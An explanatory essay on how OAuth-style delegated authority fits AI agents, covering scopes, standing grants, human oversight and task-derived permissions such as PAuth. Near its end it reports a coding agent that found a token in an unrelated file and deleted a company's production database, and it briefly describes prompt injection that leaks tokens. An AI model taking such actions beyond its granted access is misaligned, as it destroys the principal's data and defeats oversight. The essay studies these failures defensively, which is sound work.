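# Human-in-the-loop assumptions in delegated authority for AI agents

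## How authority is delegated in software, and where the person stood

Delegated authority is the power to act for someone else within limits they have set. An office manager who signs a company's cheques up to a fixed sum has it, and so does a budgeting app that reads its user's bank statements. The principal is the party whose authority is used, and the delegate is the person or software that acts for the principal. A grant is the recorded act by which the principal gives the delegate permission, and revocation is withdrawing that grant before it expires.

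Computer systems have recorded and checked grants of authority for decades. Most of their rules date from a time when a person requested the permission, carried out the action or reviewed it afterwards. An AI agent is software in which a language model chooses and takes actions through tools instead of following a fixed program, and it can work for hours unattended. Whether the old rules still hold depends on how much they relied on the person.

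*Governance of Delegated Authority Problem Space Report*, an early draft by Bucci and Lu from the Decentralized Identity Foundation, distinguishes capability from authority. A program that can delete a record has the capability. It has the authority only if someone who held the right to delete passed that right on, because no automated system generates authority. The person or organization delegating, called the principal, usually passes on less authority than it holds, and the delegation lasts for a set time, for one task, or until some condition changes. Attenuation is the rule that authority may narrow but never widen as it moves from one party to the next.

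Ibrahim and Li (2026) point out in *Overlaying Governance* that delegation in contract law transfers a duty, and that a third party, the obligee, is entitled to see that duty performed. They would like permissions for AI agents to work more like such a contract. The dominant software standard records only that a principal consented to certain kinds of access for a certain time.

### Why applications stopped asking for passwords

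That standard is OAuth 2.0, which the Internet Engineering Task Force published in October 2012. *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Hardt, 2012) first describes the practice it was meant to end. Before OAuth, a woman who wanted a printing service to fetch her pictures from a photo-sharing site gave the service her password. The service had to store it, typically in clear text, and could then do anything in the account that she could do. She could not cut off one application without changing the password and cutting off all the others, and a break-in at any of them exposed everything the password protected.

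Under OAuth, the printing service receives an access token instead of the woman's password. The token is a string that the service presents with each request to show that a grant exists. The woman types her password only at a server the photo site trusts. The standard defines four roles. The woman is the resource owner, which makes her the principal. The printing service is the client, and here the delegate. An authorization server obtains her approval and issues tokens, while a resource server holds the photos and answers requests for them. A single server may fill both of these last roles. Hardt defines a resource owner as any entity capable of granting access, so the principal need not be human, though the one in the standard's own example is.

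### The flow, step by step

The usual route through OAuth is the authorization code grant.

| Step | What the person does | What the machines do |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Request | Clicks a button in the application, such as "connect my photos" | The client sends her browser to the authorization server, along with the client's identifier and the permissions it wants |
| 2. Sign-in | Proves who she is | The authorization server checks the proof |
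| 3. Consent | Reads the screen, then approves or refuses | The authorization server displays the client and the permissions, and records the answer |
| 4. Code | Nothing | The authorization server sends the browser back to the client with a short-lived code |
| 5. Token | Nothing | The client trades the code for an access token |
| 6. Use | Nothing | The client presents the token with every request; the resource server checks it and responds |

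The permissions in the first row are scopes. A scope is a label for the kinds of operation a grant permits. In OAuth, it is just a text string whose meaning the authorization server defines. A photo site might offer `photos.read` and `photos.delete`. The client requests scopes, and the authorization server may grant fewer because of its own policy or the owner's instructions. If it does, it must tell the client which scopes it granted.

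Hardt's standard says little about consent, the step where the person matters most. The authorization server reaches a decision by asking the resource owner "or by establishing approval via other means", so it does not always have to ask. A passage on security advises the server to show who the client is, what access it requests and for how long, and adds that it is "up to the resource owner to review the information". The standard also relies on the resource owner's presence in the implicit grant, a shortcut for applications that run inside a browser, which does not authenticate the client. *Best Current Practice for OAuth 2.0 Security* (Lodderstedt, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) now advises against that shortcut because it exposes tokens to theft.

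Using an intermediate code in steps 4 and 5 keeps the token out of the browser and lets the authorization server confirm which client is requesting it. The code works only once, and Hardt recommends that it expire within ten minutes. The token lasts longer, 3,600 seconds in the standard's examples, although stating a lifetime is recommended, not required.

On each request, the resource server must then confirm that the token is valid and unexpired, and that its scope covers what the client is asking for. Lodderstedt and colleagues want the server to be stricter and verify each time that the token was meant for that particular action on that particular resource.

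None of this is a human in the loop in the strict sense, which requires a person to approve an action before it takes effect. The woman approves a grant, and any number of actions may follow under it.

### Access with nobody present

Without refresh tokens, the person would have to return to the consent screen every hour if access tokens expired after an hour. A refresh token is a second credential that the client sends only to the authorization server, in exchange for a new access token with the same scope or a narrower one. When the resource server rejects an expired access token, the client uses its refresh token to get a new one without involving the person.

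This arrangement improves security because access tokens that are easy to renew can be short-lived, which gives a thief little time to use a stolen one. But the refresh token represents everything the owner granted to that client, which makes it an attractive target, as Lodderstedt and colleagues note. They recommend that refresh tokens expire once a client has been inactive for a while. That rule ends the forgotten photo app's access, but it doesn't affect a client that never stops working. If nothing else sets an end date, that client has a standing grant, meaning a grant with no defined end.

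Service accounts remove the consent screen. A service account is an identity that belongs to a program, such as a nightly backup job. In OAuth, such programs can use the client credentials grant, in which the client proves its own identity and receives a token directly. The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework (Hardt) allows this when the client is reaching its own resources, or resources whose owner has "previously arranged" the access with the authorization server. The standard doesn't specify how to make that arrangement. In practice, an administrator creates the account and chooses its permissions, perhaps years before a given request.

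The 2012 OAuth specification already provided for clients that run with no user present, and anyone who claims that AI agents break the model has to account for this. In that case, a person made a decision in advance about a program whose behaviour its developers had already written down.

### Who is asking, what they may do, and for whom

A system can get any one of authentication, authorization and delegated authority right and the others wrong. People often conflate the three when they discuss agent security.

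Authentication establishes who someone is. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a paper for the OpenID Foundation, observes that when an agent works for a user, the service needs to know that the agent software is what it claims to be, and somebody also has to verify the user and capture her intent to delegate. OAuth does not do all of this by itself. *The OAuth 2.1 Authorization Framework* (Hardt, Parecki and Lodderstedt, 2026), the draft successor to the 2012 standard, states that OAuth is not an authentication protocol and leaves user sign-in to other specifications.

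Authorization determines whether a request may proceed. Knowing who is making the request helps but is not enough to decide. The photo site can confirm that a request to delete an album comes from the printing service and still reject it.

Delegated authority concerns whether one party may act for another. A hospital may recognise a patient's brother and be willing to show the patient her own file, but it still needs some sign that she wants him to collect it. Ibrahim and Li argue that OAuth, despite its name, mostly deals with delegation and not with authorization. An OAuth scope limits what an application may do on a user's behalf, but it does not establish what the user herself may do. If she has no right to open an album, her approval of `photos.read` should not let a printing service open it either.

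Real systems mix these up in both directions. According to South, services today often log an agent's request exactly as if the user had made it, so nobody can tell afterwards which of them acted. Tokens can name the acting party in a separate field alongside the user, which would fix the log if services issued and read such tokens. Lodderstedt and colleagues describe the opposite error. A service that accepts tokens both from users' applications and from programs acting for themselves may mistake a program's identifier for a person's. A malicious client that can choose its own identifier may then gain access to that person's data.

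### Who decides and who enforces

Large organisations usually split the checking of requests between two components. A policy decision point compares each request with written rules and returns "permit" or "deny". A policy enforcement point, such as a gateway that every call to a database must pass through, carries out that decision. The split lets a security team change the rules in one place without touching each application. Both components are automated. People write the rules beforehand and read the logs if something goes wrong.

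The enforcement point has to come before the execution boundary, where a request becomes an effect, such as a payment sent or a record deleted. Bucci and Lu say a common failure is to assume that a system will apply rules just because it is configured with them. They also say the system should refuse a request when it cannot complete a check, for instance because the network is down.

Sources disagree about where OAuth puts the authorization decision. Hardt and colleagues present it as an advantage that the authorization server evaluates policy only when it creates a token, whereas in older designs each service consulted the rules on every call. If the token already represents the authorized access, the service need only validate it. Ibrahim and Li write that the resource server still makes the actual authorization decision. The standard permits both arrangements, since a token may contain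 the full result of a policy check or merely record that a user consented to read access. The choice matters for a delegate that works for a long time. In the design that Hardt and colleagues favour, a policy change at noon doesn't affect a token issued at 11:55 until the token expires, unless someone revokes it and the service can detect the revocation.

### One incident ticket, worked twice

In an invented but ordinary case, an online shop has charged some customers twice. The engineer assigned the incident ticket needs to look at the production database, which holds the real orders. A gateway in front of the database checks every query.

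First she does the job by hand. She reads the ticket and signs in with her company account. The gateway checks with the company's policy service that an on-call engineer may read this database, and lets her in. She looks up the orders from that morning, notices that the duplicates all came through one payment provider, and writes a narrower query. After an hour and perhaps twenty queries, she finds the cause, records it in the ticket, closes the ticket and logs out. The gateway permitted every query, and for each one she chose a table, typed the query and looked at the result before choosing the next.

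The following week a similar ticket arrives, and she pastes it into an AI agent and asks for the cause. She is already a delegate, since the data and the authority over them belong to her employer, and she now passes part of that authority to the agent. The agent sends her browser to the company's authorization server with a request for one scope, `db.read`. She signs in, sees a screen with the agent's name and the words "read production database", and approves. This is proper attenuation, because the agent does not receive her permission to write to the database.

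The authorization server issues a refresh token and an access token that is valid for an hour. The language model picks a table and composes a query, and the agent presents the access token. The gateway confirms that the token is valid and covers reading, and the database returns rows that the model uses to compose the next query. When the hour is up, the agent uses the refresh token to get a new access token and continues. The gateway applies the same check to every query, whether the agent runs twenty or two thousand. Eventually the agent posts a summary in the ticket, and she reads it.

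Every step follows the standard. The gateway treats the agent like any other client application, and South classifies it the same way, but distinguishes it from conventional software by how a person instructs it. A person using conventional software presses buttons and fills in forms, and each action is a clear, auditable sign of what she wants. Here the engineer supplied a ticket and a sentence, and the model selected which data to read based on them. One click on a consent screen replaced her twenty or so choices. It is a separate question whether those choices had been protecting the database, even though no standard listed them as a safeguard. Another is what happens to the tokens once the ticket closes, since `db.read` does not refer to any ticket.

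The company could also have given the agent a service account, which removes even the click. An administrator approved the account's access long ago, the engineer only types her request, and the log shows the agent's account but not the person it was working for.

This is close to the easiest case. South judges existing OAuth adequate for an agent that stays inside one organisation and works while its user waits, but much weaker once the agent works without the user waiting or enters other organisations' systems. The engineer's agent starts in the first situation, but moves into the second when she goes to lunch, still using the same token.

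## What a present human did that no standard wrote down

When the engineer at the online shop worked her ticket by hand, she made about twenty choices, and no rule on database access required her to make any of them well. Several digital identity groups now argue that choices like hers helped keep delegation safe. Testing that claim requires knowing how late in the process a person's choice could still change the outcome.

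### Where a request becomes an effect

The execution boundary is the point where a request becomes an effect, such as a sent payment or a deleted record. A request has not crossed it while some component can still refuse the request and prevent the effect. After that, people can only reverse the effect or make up for it, though neither is possible for some effects.

To make a request, an agent's language model writes text that names a tool and gives its inputs. The program around the model, called the harness, turns that text into a request and attaches the access token. The request must then pass the gateway and reach the database. If a query deletes a record, the boundary is where the database removes it. The engineer's agent can only read, so its boundary is where rows leave the database, since nobody can take back a disclosure. An agent that runs two thousand queries crosses the boundary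 two thousand times under one grant.

A person can sometimes stop an action after pressing the button that starts it. Some email programs hold a message for a few seconds after the user clicks "send", and the user can still cancel it during that time. Instructions to a model influence its behavior but don't block any action. *The Agent Access Model*, a blog post from Cloudflare, which sells network controls, describes a team that tells its agent not to access production systems. Cloudflare would enforce that restriction in the harness and in the network.

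### In, on and out of the loop

A person in the loop must approve an action before the agent takes it. A person on the loop watches and can stop an action that otherwise goes ahead. A person out of the loop does neither, although she may read the log later. If the person supervising an agent falls asleep, the agent therefore keeps acting unless it needs her approval first.

When the engineer worked by hand, she had more control than any of these arrangements gives, because she wrote each query herself and had nothing left to approve. With the agent, she approved the grant but none of the queries. She is on the loop while she watches the queries run and can stop them, and out of the loop when she goes to lunch, even though nobody has changed a setting.

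A person can also be in the loop without being present. Client-Initiated Backchannel Authentication (CIBA), an OpenID Foundation standard, lets an agent send an approval request to the authorization server, which forwards it to the user's phone. South suggests CIBA for sensitive actions that come up hours after the user instructed the agent.

### The argument in five steps

In *Threat Model for Delegated Authority in AI-Mediated Systems*, an undated editor's draft from the Decentralized Identity Foundation, Bucci, Caballero and Karp make the fullest case that agents remove an unstated safeguard. They write that human presence "implicitly closed this gap" between the start of a session and the actions that follow. On their account, nobody had to state the assumption because a person was always there to make it true. The foundation's blog post *Authorising Autonomous Agents at Scale* lists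 human validation of the request first among the reasons ordinary OAuth delegation works. In *AI Identity*, Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung (2026) list assumptions about people that they find built into the main standards.

1. Delegation systems settle most questions of authority when the principal makes the grant.
2. Between the grant and the action, a person who was present set the pace, judged whether each action made sense, and stopped when the job was over.
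3. No standard recorded pacing, judgement or stopping as a requirement.
4. An AI agent does not reliably supply them.
5. A system that was safe with people may therefore be unsafe with agents, even though every component works as designed.

### Services do check every request

Bucci and colleagues write that systems check authorization when a session begins or when they issue a credential, not when each action occurs. This is wrong about OAuth, where the resource server validates the token on every request. The server can also learn of changes between requests. Under the Continuous Access Evaluation Protocol, which Otsuka and colleagues describe, an identity provider alerts subscribed services as soon as it revokes a token or detects an anomaly.

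A better version of the claim is that the grant fixes in advance what later checks can take into account. The problem resembles a class of software bug called time-of-check to time-of-use, a comparison Bucci and colleagues also make. In that bug, a program checks that a file is safe, but someone swaps the file before the program opens it. The shop's gateway does check again at each query, but only for whether this client may read this database, which the grant already settled. It has no information on whether the ticket is still open or whether the query concerns double charges.

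### How good a safeguard was the person?

Typing by hand slowed the engineer down, her judgement kept her away from tables unrelated to the complaint, and she stopped because she had her answer. Bucci and colleagues add that people ask when they are unsure, as when someone sent out for milk rings home to check which kind to buy. A human delegate also stops if they lose authority halfway through a task.

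People often did these things badly. *Back to the Future*, an August 2026 post by Bill Fisher and Ryan Galluzzo of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), notes that security professionals have been telling users not to share passwords since passwords began. It also describes attackers who send a victim repeated login prompts until the victim approves one to make them stop. An employee who has lost the right to see a file may well open it anyway if their account still has access.

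Carelessness weakens some parts of the safeguard more than others, though. A careless engineer still types slowly and goes home at six, and unless she writes a script, her pace limits the harm she can do. Her judgement depends on her attention and honesty, so any defence of human control has to treat it with suspicion. How much harm the safeguard prevented is unknown, since Bucci and colleagues argue from examples and do not measure it.

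### What the standards do contain

Otsuka and colleagues find that OAuth 2.0 assumes a person consents while the request is pending, and that authority passes only once, from one client to one resource server. SAML, an older standard for signing in to many services with one account, assumes a browser session that ends. According to the researchers, agents violate all of these assumptions because they act long after the user has left and call several services in a chain.

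Their description of OAuth leaves out the client credentials grant, which has no consent screen. The assumptions they list also differ from pacing, judgement and stopping. These assumptions are good evidence that designers pictured a person at a browser, but weaker evidence that designers relied on that person to catch bad requests.

CIBA provides a way to ask a person for approval after she has delegated authority, but each company has to decide which actions require it. Many services also limit how many requests a client may send per minute. This paces the client, though operators usually set the limit to protect their servers rather than the principal. The premise that standards leave the person out after she delegates authority is therefore only partly right. Standards provide ways to bring her back, but whoever deploys the system has to notice when she is absent.

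Bucci and colleagues found that none of the frameworks they reviewed represents whether the principal is still able to take part. They call this "subject agency state" and divide it into five levels: normal, temporarily unavailable, impaired, unresponsive and permanently incapacitated. Suppose a man with advancing dementia has an agent that pays his bills, and he starts sending it odd instructions. A system that checks only credentials would accept them. Under the proposal, the agent would make only the payments he had approved in advance and hold the new instructions until he recovered or someone else took over.

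The proposal is harder to accept than the diagnosis. Software would infer a person's state from how quickly they respond and how far they depart from their habits, but Bucci and colleagues leave open who has the authority to make that finding. A mistaken finding would prevent a competent person from managing their own affairs.

### What an agent supplies instead

NIST describes agents that unpredictably try several routes to a goal and that may delete whole datasets when they have broad access. Narrow permissions do not fully solve this, because an agent may exploit a vulnerability or obtain credentials that someone left unsecured.

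Agents can nonetheless pause partway through a task to ask the user for more input. The Model Context Protocol, a widely used standard for connecting language models to tools, supports this with a feature called elicitation. NIST considers elicitation very useful for keeping an agent in line with expectations, but warns that an agent could also use it to request passwords. Agents also stop when their task is done, as the shop's agent does after posting its summary.

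Bucci and colleagues are therefore too sweeping when they write that agents do not stop. Their claim is more defensible where they limit it to agents without an escalation path, meaning a route for passing a decision to a person. A developer can build such a path, and an agent with a good one may raise doubts that a tired engineer would miss. But an access token does not show whether the agent using it has an escalation path.

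### Five ways authority fails while the software works

The argument's conclusion is about what Bucci and colleagues call a valid request made for an invalid reason. They sort such failures into five categories, which the table illustrates with examples from the invented shop.

| Authority is not properly... | What goes wrong | How it could look at the shop |
|---|---|---|
| Bounded | The grant covers more than the job needs, lasts too long, or grows as it passes to other delegates | `db.read` opens customers' addresses as well as their orders |
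| Attested | No verifiable record ties the action to the authority behind it | The log shows a service account, and nobody can tell which ticket it was working on |
| Enforced | A rule exists, but nothing applies it when the action occurs | Company policy ends access when a ticket closes, but the gateway has no data on tickets |
| Authenticated | An impostor holds the credentials, or the system treats proof of identity as proof of continuing authority | Text that an attacker planted in an order note gets the agent to reveal its token |
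| Interpreted | The action is permitted, but the principal meant something else | The engineer wanted the cause, and the agent pastes thousands of customers' orders into the ticket |

Bucci and colleagues argue that time makes each of these worse, because the facts behind a grant change while the grant stays the same. Under enforcement, they include ghost execution, in which an agent keeps acting under valid credentials after the grant's purpose has ended, and systems that carry on when they cannot complete a check. They accept that carrying on is sometimes right, as with emergency access, as long as someone chose it deliberately.

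Some categories don't depend on the human being absent. A thief with a stolen token can do damage while the owner sits at her desk. In a case that Bucci and colleagues place under attestation, a system signed the permission and the request as separate documents, and an adversary attached a different request to a valid set of permissions. A person watching the screen might not have noticed. One signature over both documents fixed the flaw.

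Their longest example has a similar weakness. An agent and a human wrote a formal draft for the Internet Engineering Task Force and submitted it through an open GitHub route without the working group's authorization. The records showed a valid contributor, and an automated Slack message revealed the submission. The case illustrates how a valid account can lack authority for a particular act. But it is poor evidence that the absence of a human caused the failure, since a human co-wrote the draft.

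### The objection from unattended software

One objection is that if delegation had depended on a present human, it would have broken down long before anyone built an AI agent, because software has long run unattended. Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) note in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a draft NIST concept paper, that code has run automated cloud workloads for well over a decade, and nightly scripts go back much further. Otsuka and colleagues cite an analysis of 27 million non-human identities in companies that found 144 for every human identity. A backup job with a service account runs at machine speed and exercises no judgement, with no human in or on the loop.

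NIST's August post strengthens the objection. Fisher and Galluzzo write that many of the challenges have troubled identity systems for decades. People hand agents their own passwords, leave long-lived keys in configuration files, grant broad access because it is quicker, and run agents under their personal accounts. A survey cited by Otsuka and colleagues found that 45.6% of organisations run agents on shared keys. All of these mistakes can happen without an AI agent and with a person present. NIST's remedies are also familiar: a separate identity for each agent, short-lived and narrowly scoped tokens, and tokens that work only for the client that received them. They do not include having a person approve everything, because users who face constant prompts learn to click "allow" by reflex.

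South finds that OAuth suffices for an agent that works inside one organisation while its user waits, which seems to support the same conclusion. In that setting, a shared identity provider signs everyone in and administrators set permissions centrally. South still sees a gap when one agent serves several people with different permissions, because no popular protocol supports this. But the finding assumes a waiting user, who can read the output as it arrives and close the window if it looks wrong. It therefore limits the argument to work that nobody is waiting for or that crosses organisations, and does not refute it there.

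Defenders of the argument usually answer that older unattended software ran code fixed in advance. A developer chose the backup job's commands, a colleague may have reviewed them, and the job copied the same tables every night. An essay from the publisher O'Reilly contrasts such software with agents, which are unpredictable, like people, but lack the judgement to question a bad plan.

This answer barely addresses pacing or stopping. Long before language models existed, a faulty script could empty a database table faster than anyone could react, and a report job for a cancelled project could run every night until somebody remembered to delete it. Companies lived with both problems, so speed and persistence alone do not set agents apart from earlier software.

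The answer succeeds on judgement. People settled what the backup job would do before they gave it access, and they could read its code. The model determines what an agent will do only after access is granted, so one consent click covers choices that nobody has seen. A model that always gave the same answer would raise the same difficulty if nobody had worked through its answers beforehand, so the main problem is not that identical inputs can lead an agent to different actions, as Otsuka and colleagues stress they can. Speed and persistence therefore matter more with an agent, because a faulty script repeats one mistake while an agent that has misread its task can go on to make new ones.

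The difference is also one of degree. An agent whose only tool looks up order numbers is hardly freer than a script, while an old program that builds database commands from whatever users type may let an attacker run commands its developers never planned. The five-step argument is strongest when an agent has a wide choice of actions and nobody reviews its choices before authority is granted or before the actions take effect.

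In a February 2026 NIST paper, Booth and colleagues asked the public how AI agents differ from other software agents. They also asked how to establish least privilege, the principle that a program should have only the access it needs, when an agent's actions "might not be fully predictable when deployed". Their proposed project ranges from human approval to autonomous action, but for now it covers only agents that a company runs itself. The paper drew over 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), the notice for a November conference talk.

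NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE), which runs the project, has since released a summary of the comments and accepts more on a rolling basis, according to its page *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*. (The page now uses "SI", for super intelligence, where the concept paper used "AI".) The August post drew on the same comments. In it, Fisher and Galluzzo acknowledge that agents create new problems for identity management, and they expect the solutions to build on existing standards.

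## The assumption that the needed permissions are known in advance

The developer of a photo-printing service knows before anyone uses it that her program will list albums and download pictures, because she writes those calls into the code. She can therefore work out which scopes to request, and a colleague can check her list against the code. The customer uses the service for one purpose and picks the photos herself. The scope `photos.read` does not specify which pictures the service will fetch, but the code and the customer's selections determine that.

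A `transfer` scope allows payments of any amount to any payee, but an ordinary payment app sends only the amount its user typed to the payee she selected. The permission was always broader than the job required. The app itself had no way to use the extra authority, although a thief with the token could.

An agent that plans as it goes has no fixed list of calls to check. *Agent Authorization use cases and gap analysis* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes agents whose permissions "emerge" while they work. The paper, a draft submitted to the OAuth working group of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), sets out eleven use cases that are hard to support with the existing standard.

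### Too narrow to finish, too broad to be safe

In one example, Alice tells her assistant on Monday to plan a picnic for Saturday. The assistant reads her calendar, checks the forecast and searches for parks. It finds a spot by Tuesday afternoon and only then needs the `parks.book` and `calendar.write` permissions. If Monday's grant covered only reading, the work stops until Alice comes back. If it also covered booking, the assistant could book any park at any price from the start, even while reading web pages that might contain an attacker's instructions. Chen and colleagues warn that this problem tempts developers to request broad, long-lived "god tokens".

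The same difficulty arises with budgets. In another of their cases, a traveller allows 100 units for a whole trip, and a travel assistant passes the flight and the hotel to agents at two separate companies. Nobody knows yet how the money should be divided. If each agent may spend 100, together they could spend 200. If each may spend only 50, a 60-unit flight can't be booked, even though with a 30-unit hotel the trip would be within budget. Chen and colleagues find no standard way for the two companies to draw on one shared limit.

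Not all eleven cases involve unknown needs. Bob's home hub turns up the lights, sets the thermostat and starts the coffee at seven every weekday, and he could list those permissions today. But a house with hundreds of devices could produce thousands of scopes to approve, and a scope can't specify "weekdays at seven". In another case, a security agent must cut off a compromised employee at once. Nobody can predict whose laptop will be infected, so the agent is deliberately given broad authority in advance.

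Ibrahim and Li consider it infeasible to list every operation an agent may perform, and propose limiting the resources it can access instead. For example, an agent might be allowed to edit proposals but not budgets. This approach suits work where the risk depends on which files the agent accesses. It helps less with a bank account, where a permitted transfer from a permitted account can still send the wrong amount to the wrong person.

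### What each kind of permission lets through

*Beyond OAuth* (Sharma, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) bases its criticism of scopes on that problem. It separates the operator (the tool an agent calls) from the operands (the values the agent supplies). In "transfer $100 to Bob", "transfer" is the operator, and "$100" and "Bob" are the operands. Under OAuth, a bank can ask the user whether the agent may make transfers, but it doesn't learn that she meant a single payment of $100 to Bob.

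Finer scopes would still not cover every permission an agent might need. If a bank defined a separate scope for every combination of 200 payees and 50 ranges of amounts, it would have 10,000 scopes. None of them would cover "a quarter of my Citi balance", because that amount depends on a number held by another company.

The IETF's 2023 standard *OAuth 2.0 Rich Authorization Requests*, by Lodderstedt, Richer and Campbell, defines a more expressive format that lets a client attach structured details to its request. One example describes a payment of 123.50 euros to Merchant A, with the merchant's account number. A bank that enforces those details can refuse any other amount or payee.

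Sharma and colleagues propose deriving the permission from the user's sentence. The table compares such a permission with the other two, for a user who has asked her agent to transfer $100 to Bob.

| What the agent requests | Plain scope, `transfer` | Rich Authorization Request for $100 to Bob | Permission derived from the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 to Bob | Goes through | Goes through | Goes through |
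| $10,000 to Bob | Goes through | Bank refuses | Bank asks the user |
| $100 to a stranger | Goes through | Bank refuses | Bank asks the user |
| A second $100 to Bob | Goes through while the token is valid | Depends on whether the bank treats the approval as single-use | Outside the task, but the published check does not count payments |

For this task, a Rich Authorization Request does nearly everything the derived permission does, but it is not enough when the client cannot fill in the values yet. As Chen and colleagues point out, Alice's assistant doesn't know the price of a picnic shelter until it has found one. A draft extension, IETF's *OAuth 2.0 RAR Metadata and Error Signaling* (2026), would let a service identify the missing details when it refuses a request, so the client can ask for them partway through a task. Someone must then approve each new request, and Sharma and colleagues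 expect users to stop reading the requests.

Chen and colleagues suggest approving bounds in advance, such as at most $100 for picnic supplies within ten miles. The authorization server would check each later request against those bounds. Alice's agent could then book the park without asking her again, and the bounds would limit the loss if something went wrong. But a bound can permit more than the user's instruction does. Sharma and colleagues point out that a $500 spending cap does not entitle an agent to pay $499 when its user said $100.

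### Deriving the permission from the task

Sharma and colleagues call their system PAuth. In their main example, a user tells her agent to check what she owes on her Citi credit card and, if it is more than $1,000, to pay off a quarter of it from her Chase account. She signs the instruction's text so that the agent cannot alter it, and both banks receive a copy.

Each bank then works out for itself which calls it should expect. A language model on Chase's server translates the sentence into a short program in a restricted form of Python, which allows conditions and simple arithmetic but no loops. Nobody runs this program. Ordinary software, with no language model involved, extracts the parts that determine the transfer and discards everything else. Sharma and colleagues call the result a natural-language slice. If *b* is the Citi balance, Chase's slice amounts to this:

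- payee = the user's Citi card account
- amount = *b* / 4
- condition: *b* > 1000

Chase still needs a trustworthy value for *b*, and it does not trust the agent. So when the agent asks for the balance, Citi returns it in a signed "envelope" that also records which call produced it. If the balance is $1,200, the agent asks Chase to pay $300 and attaches the envelope. Chase verifies Citi's signature, confirms that the balance is more than $1,000 and that $300 is a quarter of it, and makes the payment. If an attacker's text has led the agent to request $301 or name John as the payee, the amount or name doesn't match, and Chase asks the user about that specific payment.

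The server also prompts the user about anything the translation cannot settle. For example, if the task says to email "the third address in my contacts file", the mail server can't read the file, so it inserts a placeholder that matches no value. If a translation breaks the grammar, it gets two more attempts. If those also fail, the server prompts the user before authorizing anything.

The design reduces privacy because every participating server reads the whole instruction. A shop or a mail provider may learn about parts of the task that don't concern it. Sharma and colleagues accept this as unavoidable, since a server cannot check an agent against a task it has not seen.

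### What AuthBench measured

To test PAuth, its developers built AuthBench, a set of 100 tasks in banking, messaging, office work, travel and shopping. They adapted most of the tasks from AgentDojo, a framework for testing whether planted text can hijack an agent. For each task, they first replayed the correct sequence of calls. They then issued a total of 634 calls that the tasks did not justify. These calls changed an amount or a payee, used a tool the task didn't need, or skipped a condition such as a price limit.

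PAuth stopped all 634, meaning that the server asked the user a question and what happened next would depend on the answer. It let all 100 tasks run without asking when the instructions were complete, and 71 when the developers kept the original wording. The instructions for the other 29 left something out or pointed to a file. The results were the same when the tools ran inside one program and when they ran on separate servers. Translation cost an average of $0.002 to $0.038 per task, depending on the model, and each server incurs this cost.

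The figure of 71 is a better guide to ordinary use than the figure of 100. One original instruction was "check and update my rent payment for the next month". The completed version adds that the scheduled payment with the subject "Rent" should be set to 1200.00. Another asked the agent to add a colleague to "the necessary channels", and the completed version names two. In both cases, somebody supplied the missing details before the test began, although agents were supposed to make that advance knowledge unnecessary.

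Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that their tasks are favourable because most are clear and self-contained. Only the five shopping tasks were written to span two services, and 56 of the 100 need fewer than three tool calls. The developers also wrote the unjustified calls themselves, so no attacker had a chance to look for gaps in the rules. Repeated payments may be one such gap. According to the paper, no permission remains after the task, but the check as described accepts any call that matches a rule and has no step that removes the rule after use. None of the paper's three kinds of unjustified call simply repeats a justified one.

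### Has the guess only moved?

One possible objection to PAuth is that it replaces a developer's guess about scopes with a language model's guess about what a sentence means. Sharma and colleagues reply that ambiguity is a separate problem. "Transfer exactly $100 to Bob" is clear, yet OAuth still requires the whole `transfer` scope to carry it out. This answers the objection for clear instructions. For ambiguous ones, two of their published rules show how much depends on the translator.

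In one task, a user who has moved house asks her agent to update her standing orders for a new landlord and to "refund that 10.00 I just got from my friend". For the refund, the translator wrote a rule that searches the ten most recent transactions and takes the first incoming payment of exactly 10.00. If two people had each sent her that sum, the rule would select whichever payment came first in the list, and the bank would send the refund without asking her.

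The printed rule for the rent looks for a standing order that already pays the new landlord's account. Someone who has just moved would normally have one to the old landlord, so the rule would find nothing and the bank would question a change she had plainly requested. Two of the paper's authors inspected the slices for all 100 tasks and judged every one faithful.

The rent error is the safer kind, since the user only has to answer a question. Sharma and colleagues argue that nearly all translation errors will be like this, because a wrong rule lets a bad call through only if the call happens to match it, and there are very many possible accounts and amounts. This argument is convincing when an attacker controls the agent, but weaker when nobody does, because the agent and the bank may run similar language models. If both take "my friend" to mean the first sender of 10.00, the agent's mistaken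 payment will match the bank's mistaken rule. The developers tried four models, three of them on only part of the benchmark, and all translated correctly. That is reassuring about clear tasks, but it doesn't show whether models make different mistakes on unclear ones.

The bank's translator is still an improvement on a developer choosing scopes. The developer has to guess before any task exists, and her choice covers everything the agent does afterwards, while the translator works from a specific task and sets permissions only for that one. It also reads no web pages or emails, so text planted there cannot reach it directly. Planted text could still affect it indirectly, because PAuth encourages agents to fill in missing details and resubmit the task, and a hijacked agent could fill in an attacker's address. The agent is supposed to highlight what it added, and the design relies on the user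 to read every task carefully before signing it.

South proposes looser versions of the same idea. A user might approve "Book my travel for the upcoming conference", and the system would turn that into several narrow permissions. Or the user might write "help me with the report, but don't access confidential data", and an AI system would help translate that into rules for ordinary software to enforce. South expects such rules to hold even if the agent misinterprets the request. They would, but the software would also enforce any mistake made in translation about which data is confidential. South offers these as design patterns, without test results.

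### The token that was only for domains

On 24 April 2026, the coding agent Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the production database of PocketOS, a small company whose software runs car rental businesses. The company's founder, Crane, published his account within days in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*. The agent was doing routine work in staging, the copy of a system that developers use for testing, when it hit a credential mismatch. To fix this, it set out to delete a storage volume at Railway, the company's hosting provider. It searched for a token, found one in an unrelated file, and deleted the volume in nine seconds with a single request.

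Crane had created the token only to add and remove custom domains, the web addresses that lead to the company's services. He writes that nothing warned him it could also delete volumes, and that Railway's tokens cannot be restricted by operation, environment or resource. Writing for Railway in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab confirms that the token had access to everything in the account. But he writes that Railway also offered tokens for a single workspace or project, and that "the right scope existed", although the screen for creating tokens did not make the options clear.

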